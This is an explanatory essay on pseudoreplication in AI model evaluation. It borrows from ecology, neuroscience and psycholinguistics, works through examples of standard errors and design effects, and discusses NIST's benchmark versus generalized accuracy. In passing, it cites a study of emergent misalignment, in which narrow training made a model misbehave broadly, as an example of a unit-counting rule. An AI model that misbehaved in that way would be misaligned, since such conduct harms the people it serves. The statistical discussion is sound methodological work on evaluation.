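# What Counts as an Independent Replicate in Frontier Model Evaluation

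## What is an independent replicate, and what is pseudoreplication?

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of inputs and using a scoring rule to turn each response into a number. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is safe to release, and regulators, customers and other researchers rely on the scores. A language model's answers vary between attempts, and another attempt costs little, so evaluators often ask the same question many times, reword it, or produce dozens of variants from one template. A few dozen distinct tests can yield many thousands of scores that way.

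How much those scores prove depends on how many of them are independent evidence for the claim. A replicate is one of several independent instances of whatever the claim is about. Pseudoreplication is testing a claim as though every measurement were a replicate when many are not. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives a simple example. To find out whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, a researcher could weigh five brains of each sex once, or one brain of each sex five times. Both plans produce ten numbers and allow a significance test, but the second compares only two mice. Ecologists named the mistake in 1984, and biologists still find it in their journals. It is at least as easy to make with a language model, because repeating a measurement takes only a few seconds.

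### The parts of an evaluation

An item is one question, task or scenario together with its scoring rule. Examples are a mathematics problem with its known answer, and a software bug for an AI agent to fix with the tests that the repaired program must pass. The prompt is the exact wording the evaluator uses to present the item to the model. A run is one response, or one attempt, by a fixed model on a fixed item with a fixed prompt. The judge is whatever scores the response, such as a program that compares two strings, a person, or a second language model. The harness is the software, tools, limits and machines used to run the evaluation.

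*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the developer Anthropic, uses different names for the same parts: "task" for item, "trial" for run and "grader" for judge. It also divides the harness into the infrastructure that runs and scores the tests, and the scaffold that lets a model act as an agent by passing it tools and returning the results. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. An agent's score therefore depends on both, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

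### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a model attempts 400 items and gets 240 right, or 60%. The target of inference is usually the model's success rate over a wider population, such as all programming problems of a certain kind. A different 400 items from that population would have given a slightly different score, and the evaluator needs to estimate how much scores vary from one set of items to another.

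Variance measures the scatter of individual scores as their average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. For scores of one and zero with a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.24, giving a standard deviation of 0.49. The standard error is the typical distance between the final estimate and its target over repetitions of the whole study, with fresh items each time. When the n scores are independent, the standard error of their mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. With 400 items, that is 0.49/20, or about 2.4 percentage points.

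A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 55.2% to 64.8%. If many evaluators repeated the study from scratch and computed their own intervals, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the target. A significance test divides an observed difference by its standard error and calculates how often chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large. By convention, researchers call a result significant when that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, which means accepting a false positive in 5% of the cases where no real difference exists.

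The width of the interval depends on n. If the evaluator runs each of the 400 items ten times and enters 4,000 as n, the interval shrinks from 4.8 points either side to 1.5, even though there are no new items. If the model tends to get the same items right every time, the wider interval was about right, and the narrower one understates how far the score could move with other items.

### Leaf bags on a lake bottom

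In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert (1984) illustrated the problem with an example about rotting leaves. A researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten metres. The researcher fills sixteen nylon bags with leaves, sinks eight at each depth, collects them after a month and measures how much organic matter each has lost.

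In the sound version, the eight bags lie at scattered places along each depth line, ideally at random. In the lazy version, all eight lie at a single spot on each line. Hurlbert wrote that a significance test on the lazy data is legitimate, but a significant result is evidence only of a difference between two spots, one at one metre and the other at ten. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, which the data cannot rule out because nobody measured how decay varies along a line. The experimental units are the places where the bags lie, and the bags are only instruments for measuring decay there. Experimental units are the things that a researcher must draw or treat independently if the data are to test the claim.

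He therefore defined pseudoreplication as "testing for treatment effects with an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation against which a test compares the observed difference. Variation among eight bags at one spot is a suitable error term for a claim about that spot, but it is far too small for a claim about a whole depth line. The mistake is using that design and test to support a claim about depth. Placing the bags together and running the same test would be fine if the researcher claimed only that the two spots differ.

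Evaluation data work the same way. A thousand responses to one question give a very good estimate of how a model answers that question. They become pseudoreplicates when someone uses the variation among them to measure the uncertainty of a claim about questions in general.

### Four forms of the error

Hurlbert distinguished several forms of pseudoreplication. The most common in the field experiments he reviewed was simple pseudoreplication, in which each treatment has only one experimental unit and the researcher tests for an effect using many samples from that unit. R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, made this mistake in a potato trial published in 1923. Half of the land received farmyard manure and the other half received none. Fisher tested for an effect of manure, found none, and soon saw his mistake. An AI laboratory makes the same mistake if it trains one model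 with a new safety method and one without it, then tests whether the method works by comparing thousands of responses from the two models.

In temporal pseudoreplication, a researcher samples one unit on successive dates and counts the dates as replicates. An evaluator does the same by giving an unchanged model the same items every day for a month and treating the thirty daily scores as thirty independent tests of its ability.

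In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the researcher has true replicates but pools their data, which discards the variation among them. Hurlbert's invented example tests whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, using two plots fenced against foxes and two left open. Males make up 22 of 35 voles (63%) and 9 of 16 (56%) in one pair of plots, and 15 of 25 (60%) and 97 of 227 (43%) in the other. Pooling each pair gives 61% against 44%, and a chi-square test on the pooled counts is significant, so foxes seem to alter the sex ratio. But three of the plots have similar ratios, and the result depends on the fourth, which also happened to supply most of the animals. Counting each plot once gives averages of 59.5% and 51.5%, which is weak evidence with only two plots per treatment. An evaluator makes the same mistake by running 50 items 20 times each and computing the standard error from the 1,000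 pooled scores instead of from the variation among the 50 items.

Implicit pseudoreplication occurs when researchers report means with standard errors or confidence intervals computed from samples within a single unit, then discuss the difference between the means as if it had passed a statistical test, though they ran none. For example, a paper might plot two models' scores with error bars that reflect only repeated runs on a handful of scenarios, then call one model safer because the bars do not overlap. Hurlbert thought standard deviations were less misleading in such cases, since they describe scatter without implying how precisely the target has been estimated.

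### The beetles and the useless herbicide

The error's effect on conclusions is easiest to see when the truth is known. Hurlbert imagined a large field with an average of 51 beetles per square metre and a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A researcher who does not know that the herbicide has no effect sets out to test it.

In the first design, the researcher splits the field into two halves that look identical, although one has 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50, with a variance of 64 in each. A first round of sampling finds no significant difference between them. The researcher then sprays one half, waits 48 hours and samples both again. In the second design, the researcher marks out a grid of small plots over the whole field, randomly picks some to spray and an equal number as controls, and takes one sample from each.

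Any significant difference after spraying is a false positive. Hurlbert calculated how often one would turn up as the number of samples per half, or of plots per group, increases:

| Samples or plots per group | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, one half sprayed | 6% | 9% | 16% | 42% | 88% |
| False positives, random plots sprayed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The values in the first row rise because the two halves differ by two beetles per square metre for reasons unrelated to the herbicide. Taking more samples shrinks the standard error of each half's mean but doesn't change the underlying difference. The standard error of the difference is about 1.1 at 100 samples a side and about 0.65 at 300, so a gap of two becomes much easier to detect. The test correctly detects a true difference between two pieces of land, but the researcher reads it as an effect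 of the spray. In the second design, each new plot has its own local conditions, which fall on the sprayed and unsprayed groups at random, and the test accounts for them correctly at any sample size.

The first round of sampling gave no protection either, because ten samples a side had a 9% chance of detecting the difference between the halves. Finding no difference with few samples is weak evidence that two units are the same, and no two fields, ponds or tanks are ever exactly the same.

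Hurlbert drew from this a criterion for telling true replication from false. It is based on what would happen if one collected more and more of the items being counted, either before any treatment or with a treatment that does nothing. The items are replicates for the claim if the chance of a significant difference would stay at 5%, but not if it would climb towards certainty. Applying the criterion requires no data, only a clear statement of the claim and an honest answer about what would vary if someone redid the study.

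Pseudoreplication arises in model evaluation in much the same way. Suppose two models are equally good at some type of competition mathematics problem, and an evaluator tests them on 30 problems drawn at random. By chance, model A solves three that model B misses, B solves one that A misses, and they agree on the rest. A binomial test on three against one gives a p-value of 0.63, so there is no evidence of a difference. The evaluator then runs the set ten times with the models' randomness switched off, gets identical answers each time, and counts thirty against ten. The p-value falls to about 0.002. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) argues more generally that if every rerun produces the same table of wins and losses, reruns add no evidence, yet the p-value can shrink without limit as they accumulate. Rerunning a small test set is common. The same paper reports that, as of autumn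 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of models, ran the 30 problems of the AIME25 mathematics test ten times each, but ran MMLU Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, once.

It is fine to run thirty problems ten times each. Repeated measurements make each unit's value more precise, and Hurlbert recommended taking them where they help, but they do not increase the number of units. In his view, the simplest safe procedure is to average each unit's samples and analyse only those averages.

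### Conditions for a genuine replicate

Lazic and colleagues turned the idea into a checklist for laboratory biology that separates three easily confused units. The biological unit is what the conclusion is about, the experimental unit is what the researcher assigns to a condition, and the observational unit is what the researcher measures. In a drug trial, the patient may be all three. In a study that doses pregnant mice and counts cells in the brains of their offspring, the biological unit is the offspring, the observational unit is the cell, and the experimental unit is the mother, so the sample size is the number of mothers.

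An experimental unit counts as a genuine replicate, Lazic and colleagues wrote, when it meets these conditions:

1. The researcher allocates it to its condition independently of the other units.
2. The researcher applies the treatment to it independently, so that a slip such as a double dose affects that unit alone.
3. The units do not influence one another, above all on the outcome of interest.

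The offspring of a mother dosed during pregnancy fail all three conditions because they enter the treatment group together, receive the drug through her bloodstream, and compete in the womb. Mice that share a cage and a water bottle fail the second condition even if the researcher assigned each one at random. The paper illustrates the third with a class of students who copy from each other when the examiner leaves the room. Copying makes their marks more similar, so a standard error that treats each student as independent is too small.

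Most model evaluations do not assign treatments. The evaluator gives every model the same items and measures what happens, so the study is closer to the leaf bags at two depths than to the herbicide example. Hurlbert called such studies mensurative. Their samples need to be dispersed over the whole range that the claim covers. The first condition therefore applies to how the items are drawn. Each item should enter the test independently of the others, which does not happen when ten items come from one template. The second and third conditions concern what the results have in common while the evaluation runs. A machine that times out during one afternoon can lower every score from that afternoon, just as one faulty air pump can harm every tank connected to it.

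Lazic and colleagues also stress that a study can have many experimental units and still not support conclusions about the population of interest. In one example, a researcher shows a monkey a hundred pictures in random order and records from a single neuron. The hundred trials are genuine replicates for a claim about that neuron in that monkey. But for a claim about monkeys in general, the sample size is one regardless of the p-value, and adding a second monkey would raise it only to two.

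### Partial dependence: from a hundred items to twenty-seven

In most real cases, measurements fall somewhere between independent and complete repeats. Ten reading questions about one passage may all differ, but a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong for that reason. Results that tend to be alike because they share a source, such as this passage, form a cluster.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike scores within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. When ρ is 0, scores on two questions about the same passage are no more alike than scores on two questions about different passages. When ρ is 1, every question about a passage gets the same score, so a second question adds no information.

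The effect on the standard error follows from a short calculation. Let each score have variance σ², and let two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m such scores is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² to get the variance of the mean leaves

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance the mean would have if the scores were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. The effective sample size, n divided by the design effect, is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

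If an evaluation has 100 questions, ten on each of ten passages, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or about 27. If the model gets half the questions right, the standard deviation of the question scores is 0.5. The usual formula then gives a standard error of 5 points and a confidence interval of about 10 points either side. The correct standard error is 5 × √3.7, or about 9.6 points, and the correct interval is about 19 points either side.

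Writing more questions on the same passages hardly helps. With 100 questions on each of the ten passages, the evaluator has 1,000 questions but an effective sample size of 33, and more questions cannot raise it above 10/0.3, or 33.3. Spreading the original 100 questions over twenty passages, with five on each, would have given an effective sample size of 45.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish, whose interviewers visited households in clusters, brought the design effect into general use, and language model researchers have recently begun to use it too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites both Kish's formula and Hurlbert's sacrificial pseudoreplication as reasons to analyse results by item instead of by response.

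Partial dependence raises the false positive rate of a significance test. Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues (2025), in *Better statistical reporting does not lead to statistical rigour*, examined a case typical of neuroscience, with two groups of three mice, six cells from each mouse, and ρ = 0.5, which means that cells within a mouse vary as much as mice do. A t-test that treats the cells as independent has a false positive rate of 33% instead of the nominal 5%. They found that lowering the significance threshold helps only modestly, as does adding more mice while still treating the cells as independent.

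### How often researchers make the mistake

Hurlbert examined 156 papers on ecological field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s. They reported 176 separate studies, of which 48 (27%) involved pseudoreplication. His definition excluded studies without a significance test, and among the 101 studies that used inferential statistics the share was 48%. Pseudoreplication was more common in more difficult work. It occurred in half of all the studies of small mammals, where a replicate means another fenced plot of land, and in 10% of the studies of freshwater plankton, where it may mean another tank.

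A decade later, Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, reviewed 892 articles from the same journals, nearly all published in 1992. Of the 119 that reported field manipulations with inferential statistics, 14 (12%) were pseudoreplicated, or 17 (14%) if three doubtful cases are included. Many of the papers cited Hurlbert, but some of the drop from his 48% probably comes from a difference in method. Hurlbert judged from the published papers alone, whereas Heffner and colleagues also wrote to the authors they had found at fault and reread the papers in light of the replies. Before that step their figure was 29%, and in several cases unclear descriptions of the design had misled them.

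Biomedical research shows no such improvement. In a random sample of 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring, Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in 46% and correct replication in only 22%; the rest did not report enough to tell. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found clear cases in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected cases in another 36%.

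In the largest of these surveys, Eleftheriou and colleagues scored 345 papers on mouse models of fragile X syndrome, an inherited developmental disorder, and 300 on mouse models of neurological disorders in general, all from 2001 to 2024. Two people scored each paper without seeing each other's verdict, and they gave unclear papers the benefit of the doubt. A majority of the papers in both groups had at least one pseudoreplicated figure. One such figure was enough to count a paper, however many sound figures it had, and the survey covered only papers whose design left room for the error. Among the fragile X papers, the share that reported their statistics adequately rose by 53 percentage points after 2012, while the share found to have pseudoreplication rose by 14 points. The researchers attribute the second increase to easier detection. Peter Kind, who co-led the work, said in The Transmitter's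 *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* that when he raises the problem as a reviewer, authors commonly answer that the practice is standard in the field.

For language models, the evidence on pseudoreplication consists of warnings and single cases, which cannot show how common it is. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists who experiment on models, lists analysing 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants among its threats to validity. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules in machine learning, gives an example from its own data. Its original plan counted 90 pairs of results as independent, although many of the pairs were two readings of the same trained run. That count overstated the effective sample size roughly tenfold and made a difference statistically significant when the correct analysis did not, although the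 size of the difference was the same in both.

The error is hard to spot from outside because pooling can narrow the interval without changing the headline number or anything else. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, guards against this by deciding in advance to count each distinct prompt, together with its paraphrases and every response to any of them, as one unit. A set of 195 test prompts contains 75 units under that rule. The paper also discloses that it counted all 195 prompts for one group of measurements, which gave it about two and a half times as many observations as its own rule allows.

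## Which unit has to be replicated for which claim?

The emergent misalignment study counted each prompt and its paraphrases as one unit, which is the right count for a claim about how a model behaves across different prompts. For a claim about how rewording the same prompts affects the model's behavior, each paraphrase would be a separate unit.

Repeated runs of one question are replicates only for claims about that question. If a model refuses a dangerous question in 90 of 100 runs, the evaluator has 100 replicates for estimating the refusal rate on that question, and the standard error is 3 percentage points. For a claim about dangerous questions in general, the evaluator has only one replicate and cannot compute a standard error.

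Whether runs, paraphrases or clones count as replicates depends on the claim they are meant to support. It helps to imagine someone redoing the study from scratch to check that claim, and to ask what they would keep and what they would draw again. Anything they would draw again is a source of error in the estimate, and the number of independent draws limits how small that error can get.

### Fixed and random factors

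In statistics, a factor is anything that varies across a set of measurements, and its levels are the values it takes. In an evaluation, the items are one factor, the wordings are another, and the models are a third if there are several. A factor is fixed when the claim covers only the levels in the study, so a repeat of the study would use the same ones. It is random when those levels represent a larger population and a repeat would draw new ones.

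The choice changes the arithmetic. Let a model's true success rate differ from item to item with variance τ², and let single runs on an item scatter around that item's rate with variance σ². The evaluator averages over k items with r runs each. If the items are fixed, the variance of the average is σ²/(kr), which extra runs can shrink to almost nothing. If the items are random, it is

τ²/k + σ²/(kr),

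and extra runs shrink only the second term. The first term falls only when k rises.

Calling items random is usually an idealisation, because people rarely draw benchmark questions at random from a list of all possible questions. They write them, or collect them from exams and code repositories, and hope that the result is about as good as a random sample from some population. The evaluator should be able to say what that population is. The same factor can also be fixed in one sentence of a report and random in the next. "The model solved 71% of these problems" treats the problems as fixed, while "the model is good at mathematics" treats them as a sample.

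### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

"The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy", a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark, criticised the statistics psychologists used in research on language. In a hypothetical experiment, thirty people see twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and a researcher times how fast they recognise each word. The researcher averages each person's times for nouns and for verbs, then tests the difference against the variation among people. This analysis treats people as a random factor and words as a fixed one. A significant advantage for nouns is good evidence that other people would also recognise these twenty nouns faster than these twenty verbs.

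The researcher wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general, but a few of the chosen nouns may be very common words. New participants would keep confirming the difference because they all see the same list. Clark complained that researchers sampled both words and people but accounted only for the sampling of people.

His remedy was to treat both factors as random at once. Let F1 be the usual test statistic, the ratio of the variation between conditions to the error variation, computed with people as the units, and let F2 be the same statistic computed with words as the units. The joint statistic F′ was laborious to compute, so Clark recommended a lower bound that needs only the other two:

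min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2).

If F1 is 5 and F2 is 4, min F′ is 20/9, or 2.2. With a few dozen people and a few dozen words, F has to reach about 4 for significance, so an effect that is significant on one test and nearly significant on the other can be far from significant on the joint test. In a university seminar, Schuurman (2011) showed an experiment on repetition whose main effect was significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but had a p-value of 0.195 by min F′.

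The harm the fallacy does depends on how much the words differ. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate false positive rates. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, or in at least half of tests at the usual 5% threshold. The joint tests, by contrast, are very conservative when items differ little or when people all respond to the treatment in much the same way.

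Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, disputed this remedy. They granted that Clark's critique had profoundly affected practice, but thought that researchers had misunderstood it. As Schuurman summarises their case, experimenters often match the two word lists carefully, or rotate the words through the conditions, rather than picking words at random, and differences between words then bias F1 much less. Comparisons between AI models usually have some of this protection, since both models get the same items and an unusually hard item tends to lower both scores. It does not help when one model happens to be strong on the particular items in the test, or when the claim is about a single model's score.

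### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), applies the distinction to AI benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The questions are a fixed factor in benchmark accuracy and a random factor in generalized accuracy. Evaluators commonly publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

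The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are much the same, but their uncertainties differ. The usual error bar treats the questions as independent draws. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, this error bar is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Pseudoreplication usually makes error bars too narrow, but error bars computed from the spread of question scores are too wide when the questions are fixed. Some of that spread comes from differences in question difficulty, which are then not a source of error. For example, the earlier model got 60% on 400 items, with a standard error of 2.4 points. If it gives the same answers on every run, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, and the standard error for that claim is zero.

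To get the right error bar for benchmark accuracy, an evaluator needs at least two runs on each item, because with only one they can't tell a hard item from an unlucky attempt. Extra runs also make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise, as NIST points out, because they reduce the run-to-run noise in each item's score.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. On GPQA-Diamond, the error bars are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is reliably better on these questions, but the data are not enough to tell whether it would be better on others like them.

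The gap between the two error bars varies by task. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, another of the three benchmarks. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. NIST used a mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates item differences and run noise together, and found that the models were more consistent from run to run on a given table question but varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would therefore learn relatively little from rerunning the table questions, because more of the uncertainty about performance on table questions in general comes from which ones are in the set.

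The meaning of generalized accuracy depends on which questions count as "similar" to those in the benchmark. For GPQA-Diamond, these might be the questions the same writers would have produced under the same instructions, which is a much narrower set than "science". The usual error bar is valid for the set of similar questions only if the benchmark's questions are independent draws from it, and questions that share a template or source text are not independent.

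### From claim to unit

NIST's pair covers two common claims, but evaluation reports make several others, some narrower and some much wider. The table lists the claims from narrowest to widest.

| Claim | What a repeat would keep | What a repeat would draw again |
|---|---|---|
| This model succeeds on this item 70% of the time | Model, item, prompt | Runs |
| This model scores 70% on these items | Model, items, prompts | Runs on every item |
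| This model scores 70% on these items under other wordings | Model, items | Paraphrases of every item |
| This model succeeds at 70% of tasks of this kind | Model | Sources, or items if each has its own source |
| This training method raises success on tasks of this kind | Training method | Trained models, with and without the method, and sources |
| Frontier models in general succeed at 70% of tasks of this kind | Only the definition of a frontier model | Separately developed models, and sources |

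The last column lists the experimental units. The judge and harness are held fixed in every row unless the claim is meant to hold for other judges and harnesses too.

The last two rows each list two units, like the people and words in Clark's example, and a study can have too few of either. Testing twenty models on one scenario gives little evidence about scenarios in general, and even a thousand scenarios give little evidence about models in general if only one model is tested. A claim about a training method requires several trained models for the same reason that a study that doses pregnant mice requires several mothers.

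Some claims in the last row are narrower than they look. If "frontier models" means the five systems a company could buy this month, and the evaluator has tested all five, then models are a fixed factor and the choice of models adds no sampling error. But the claim covers only those five, so it will no longer apply to all frontier models once a sixth is released.

### Ten thousand responses and four standard errors

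A hypothetical evaluation illustrates how much the choice of unit matters. An evaluator starts with 50 sources, such as scenario templates, and makes 4 clones from each source and 5 paraphrases of each clone. The model responds to each paraphrase 10 times, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 × 10 = 10,000 responses, and it succeeds in half of them.

The total variance of a single score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose it divides like this:

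- 0.04 lies between sources, which means that the model's success rate varies from source to source with a standard deviation of 20 points;
- 0.02 lies between clones of the same source, a standard deviation of about 14 points;
- 0.01 lies between paraphrases of the same clone, a standard deviation of 10 points;
- 0.18 lies between runs of the same prompt.

The study had 10,000 runs, 1,000 paraphrases, 200 clones and 50 sources. An evaluator who treats every run as independent divides the total variance of 0.25 by 10,000, takes the square root, and reports a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct calculation divides each variance component by the number of independent draws at its own level, and includes only the levels that a repeat of the study would draw again.

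| The claim covers | Variance of the average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompts | 0.18/10,000 | 0.42 points | ± 0.8 |
| New wordings of the same clones | the above + 0.01/1,000 | 0.53 points | ± 1.0 |
| New clones from the same sources | the above + 0.02/200 | 1.13 points | ± 2.2 |
| New sources | the above + 0.04/50 | 3.05 points | ± 6.0 |

The naive figure of 0.5 is a little too large for the same prompts, as NIST also found. It is about right for new wordings, but only by coincidence, and it is too small by a factor of six for new sources. The variance in the bottom row is 0.000928, and 0.25/0.000928 is about 269, so the 10,000 responses provide as much evidence about tasks of this kind as about 269 independent responses would.

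The sources account for 86% of the variance in the bottom row (0.0008 out of 0.000928). Running every prompt a million times instead of ten would only lower the standard error from 3.05 points to 3.02.

Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 52% of tasks of this kind. The measured 50% is two points below that threshold. This gap is four times the naive standard error, which makes the model look safely below the threshold. But it is only two-thirds of the correct standard error, so a true rate of 55% would not be very surprising.

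The evaluator can calculate the right standard errors without knowing the four components. Averaging the 200 responses from each source gives 50 numbers, which in this example have a standard deviation of about 21.5 points. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 3.05. For the claim about new clones, the evaluator would average the 50 responses to each clone and calculate the standard deviation of those averages around the average for their own source. That is 16 points, and dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 1.13.

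### The charge that pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem

If the unit depends on the claim, a sceptic may wonder whether pseudoreplication is an error or just a label reviewers apply when they read a wider claim into a study than its author made. Several biologists have argued something close to this. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009), Schank and Koehnle argued that the core ideas rest on a misunderstanding of statistical independence, and that no universal criteria exist for accepting or rejecting experimental research. In a follow-up, they gave the example of fish that share a pond. Measuring one fish, they wrote, gives no information about the body size of the others, so the measurements are independent.

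Hurlbert (2010), in *Pseudoreplication capstone*, replied that independence can be judged only for a given data set and stated hypothesis. Random samples from a sprayed plot and an unsprayed one are independent for testing whether the plots differ, but not for testing whether the spray has an effect.

Whether two fish from the same pond are independent also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows the average size of fish in the pond learns nothing about the second fish from the first, but someone who doesn't should expect the second to be large if the first is enormous, because the pond may be a rich one. Similarly, in the example with 10,000 responses, two responses to the same prompt are uncorrelated for anyone who knows that prompt's success rate, but as evidence about tasks of this kind they have a correlation of 0.07/0.25, or 0.28. Schank and Koehnle are right about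 fish within a pond, but their argument doesn't support claims about ponds in general.

They also complained that averaging within units loses statistical power. Hurlbert answered that averaging loses no power, because a full nested analysis gives the same F and p-value for the treatment effect as an analysis of the unit averages. This is true when every unit has the same number of measurements. He also argued on practical grounds that researchers have to decide what the experimental units are before the study begins, because otherwise they can't know what to set up and treat.

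The ecologist Lauri Oksanen had argued more radically, in *Logic of experiments in ecology* (2001), that one treated lake and one untreated lake, assigned at random, are normally enough to test a scientific prediction. The prediction covers every system of a certain kind, so Oksanen reasoned that it must hold for any one of them. The paper also argued that ecologists who insist on replicates end up working in small enclosures, where rival theories may predict the same result. Oksanen thought it better to run the experiment once at the right scale, then let others repeat it elsewhere and combine the results by meta-analysis.

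Oksanen also wanted significance tests in unreplicated experiments, and gave a formula for reading them. Let p₁ be the probability that sampling error within the two sites explains the observed difference, and p₂ the probability that some local factor other than the treatment explains it. The probability of seeing the difference without any treatment effect is then

p₀ = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

p₁ can be calculated statistically, but estimating p₂ requires knowledge of the system. If experts agree that p₂ is close to zero, the ordinary p-value is adequate. But if p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.3, then p₀ is about 0.30, and it would still be about 0.30 after a million more samples from the same two sites. The formula fairly expresses Hurlbert's own objection.

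Hurlbert's reply, *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004), returns to the case of a treatment that does nothing, like the herbicide in the beetle example. With enough measurements, the two lakes will almost certainly differ significantly, and the difference has an even chance of being in the direction the theory predicted. A useless treatment therefore has nearly a 50% chance of "confirming" the theory, compared with 2.5% in a properly replicated test at the 5% level.

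Oksanen's argument holds for some claims. If someone claims that no current model can carry out a certain attack, one success by one model refutes the claim, and replication adds only assurance that the success was real. But no single task can test a claim about a rate, such as that a model completes half of all tasks of a certain kind, because the rate implies nothing definite about any one task. Oksanen himself made an exception for predicted effects so weak that background noise could explain the result, and a three-point gap between two models is usually that weak.

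One of Oksanen's suggestions could also suit AI laboratories, where training is expensive. When a treatment is too costly to repeat, a researcher can replicate only the controls and check whether the one treated unit stands out. A laboratory could compare one model trained with a new safety method against several trained in the ordinary way. The weakness, as Oksanen acknowledged, is that the treated unit could stand out because the treatment shifts the average or only because it makes outcomes more variable.

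Hurlbert also conceded a simple error in the first line of his 1984 abstract, which had implied that any significance test on unreplicated treatments is pseudoreplication. A researcher can apply a different dose of fertiliser to each of several plots, fit a line through the yields, and use the scatter around the line as the error term. The test is valid even though no dose is replicated. Hurlbert insisted that pseudoreplication is a mistake of analysis and interpretation, so a design alone cannot amount to pseudoreplication.

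Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, accepted that point but criticized reviewers. One of the two researchers had studied a Scottish hill farm where a single fence kept livestock off about half the land. The resulting paper tested whether the vegetation differed between the two sides of the fence, and stated at the outset that it was not testing the effect of grazing. One journal rejected it and another delayed it, both over pseudoreplication. The charge was wrong by Hurlbert's definition, because the error term suited the hypothesis. Davies and Gray also surveyed ecologists, and 58% of the 103 respondents had faced a question where they felt that pseudoreplication was unavoidable. Reviewers who had never met the problem in their own work were more likely to reject such a paper or demand resubmission (59%, compared with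 36% of those who had). The respondents probably selected themselves, so the survey is better evidence that this frustration exists than of how common it is.

Their defence works only while the claim stays narrow, and claims tend to broaden. Davies and Gray wrote that they had probably been overcautious about the fence, because grazing was the only reasonable explanation for the difference. They may well be right, but that judgement rests on knowledge of hill farms, not on the test. Botanists still publish comparisons of polluted and clean sites that attribute the differences to pollution without acknowledging the inference. Kozlov (2024) objected to one such comparison because neither the high nor the low pollution level was replicated. A model evaluation paper can make a similar inference when its methods section describes a particular set of items and its abstract makes a claim about a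 named ability.

Davies and Gray also asked which population their plots were supposed to represent. It could be the grassland on that farm, upland grassland in Britain, or every grassland in the world. They thought the choice was often somewhat arbitrary, and said it should depend on the inferences the researcher wants to make. Researchers who use a benchmark of coding problems face the same question, and they cannot answer it from the scores.

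### When clustering calls for no adjustment

Many economists routinely use clustered standard errors, which treat whole groups, such as the residents of one state, as the independent units. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how units were sampled and how treatment was assigned, rather than on the usual justification that outcomes within a group are correlated.

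In the 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. A coin toss decided whether each person got a treatment, which raised the outcome by one in half of the clusters and lowered it by one in the other half, so the average effect was zero. They then drew a random 1% of the people ten thousand times. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was much too cautious. It was 0.051, about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true effect every time.

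The clustered and ordinary standard errors are both correct, but for different targets. The clustered one assumes that the population has clusters the sample missed. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been right and the ordinary one wrong. The researcher cannot tell from the sample alone whether the population has more clusters.

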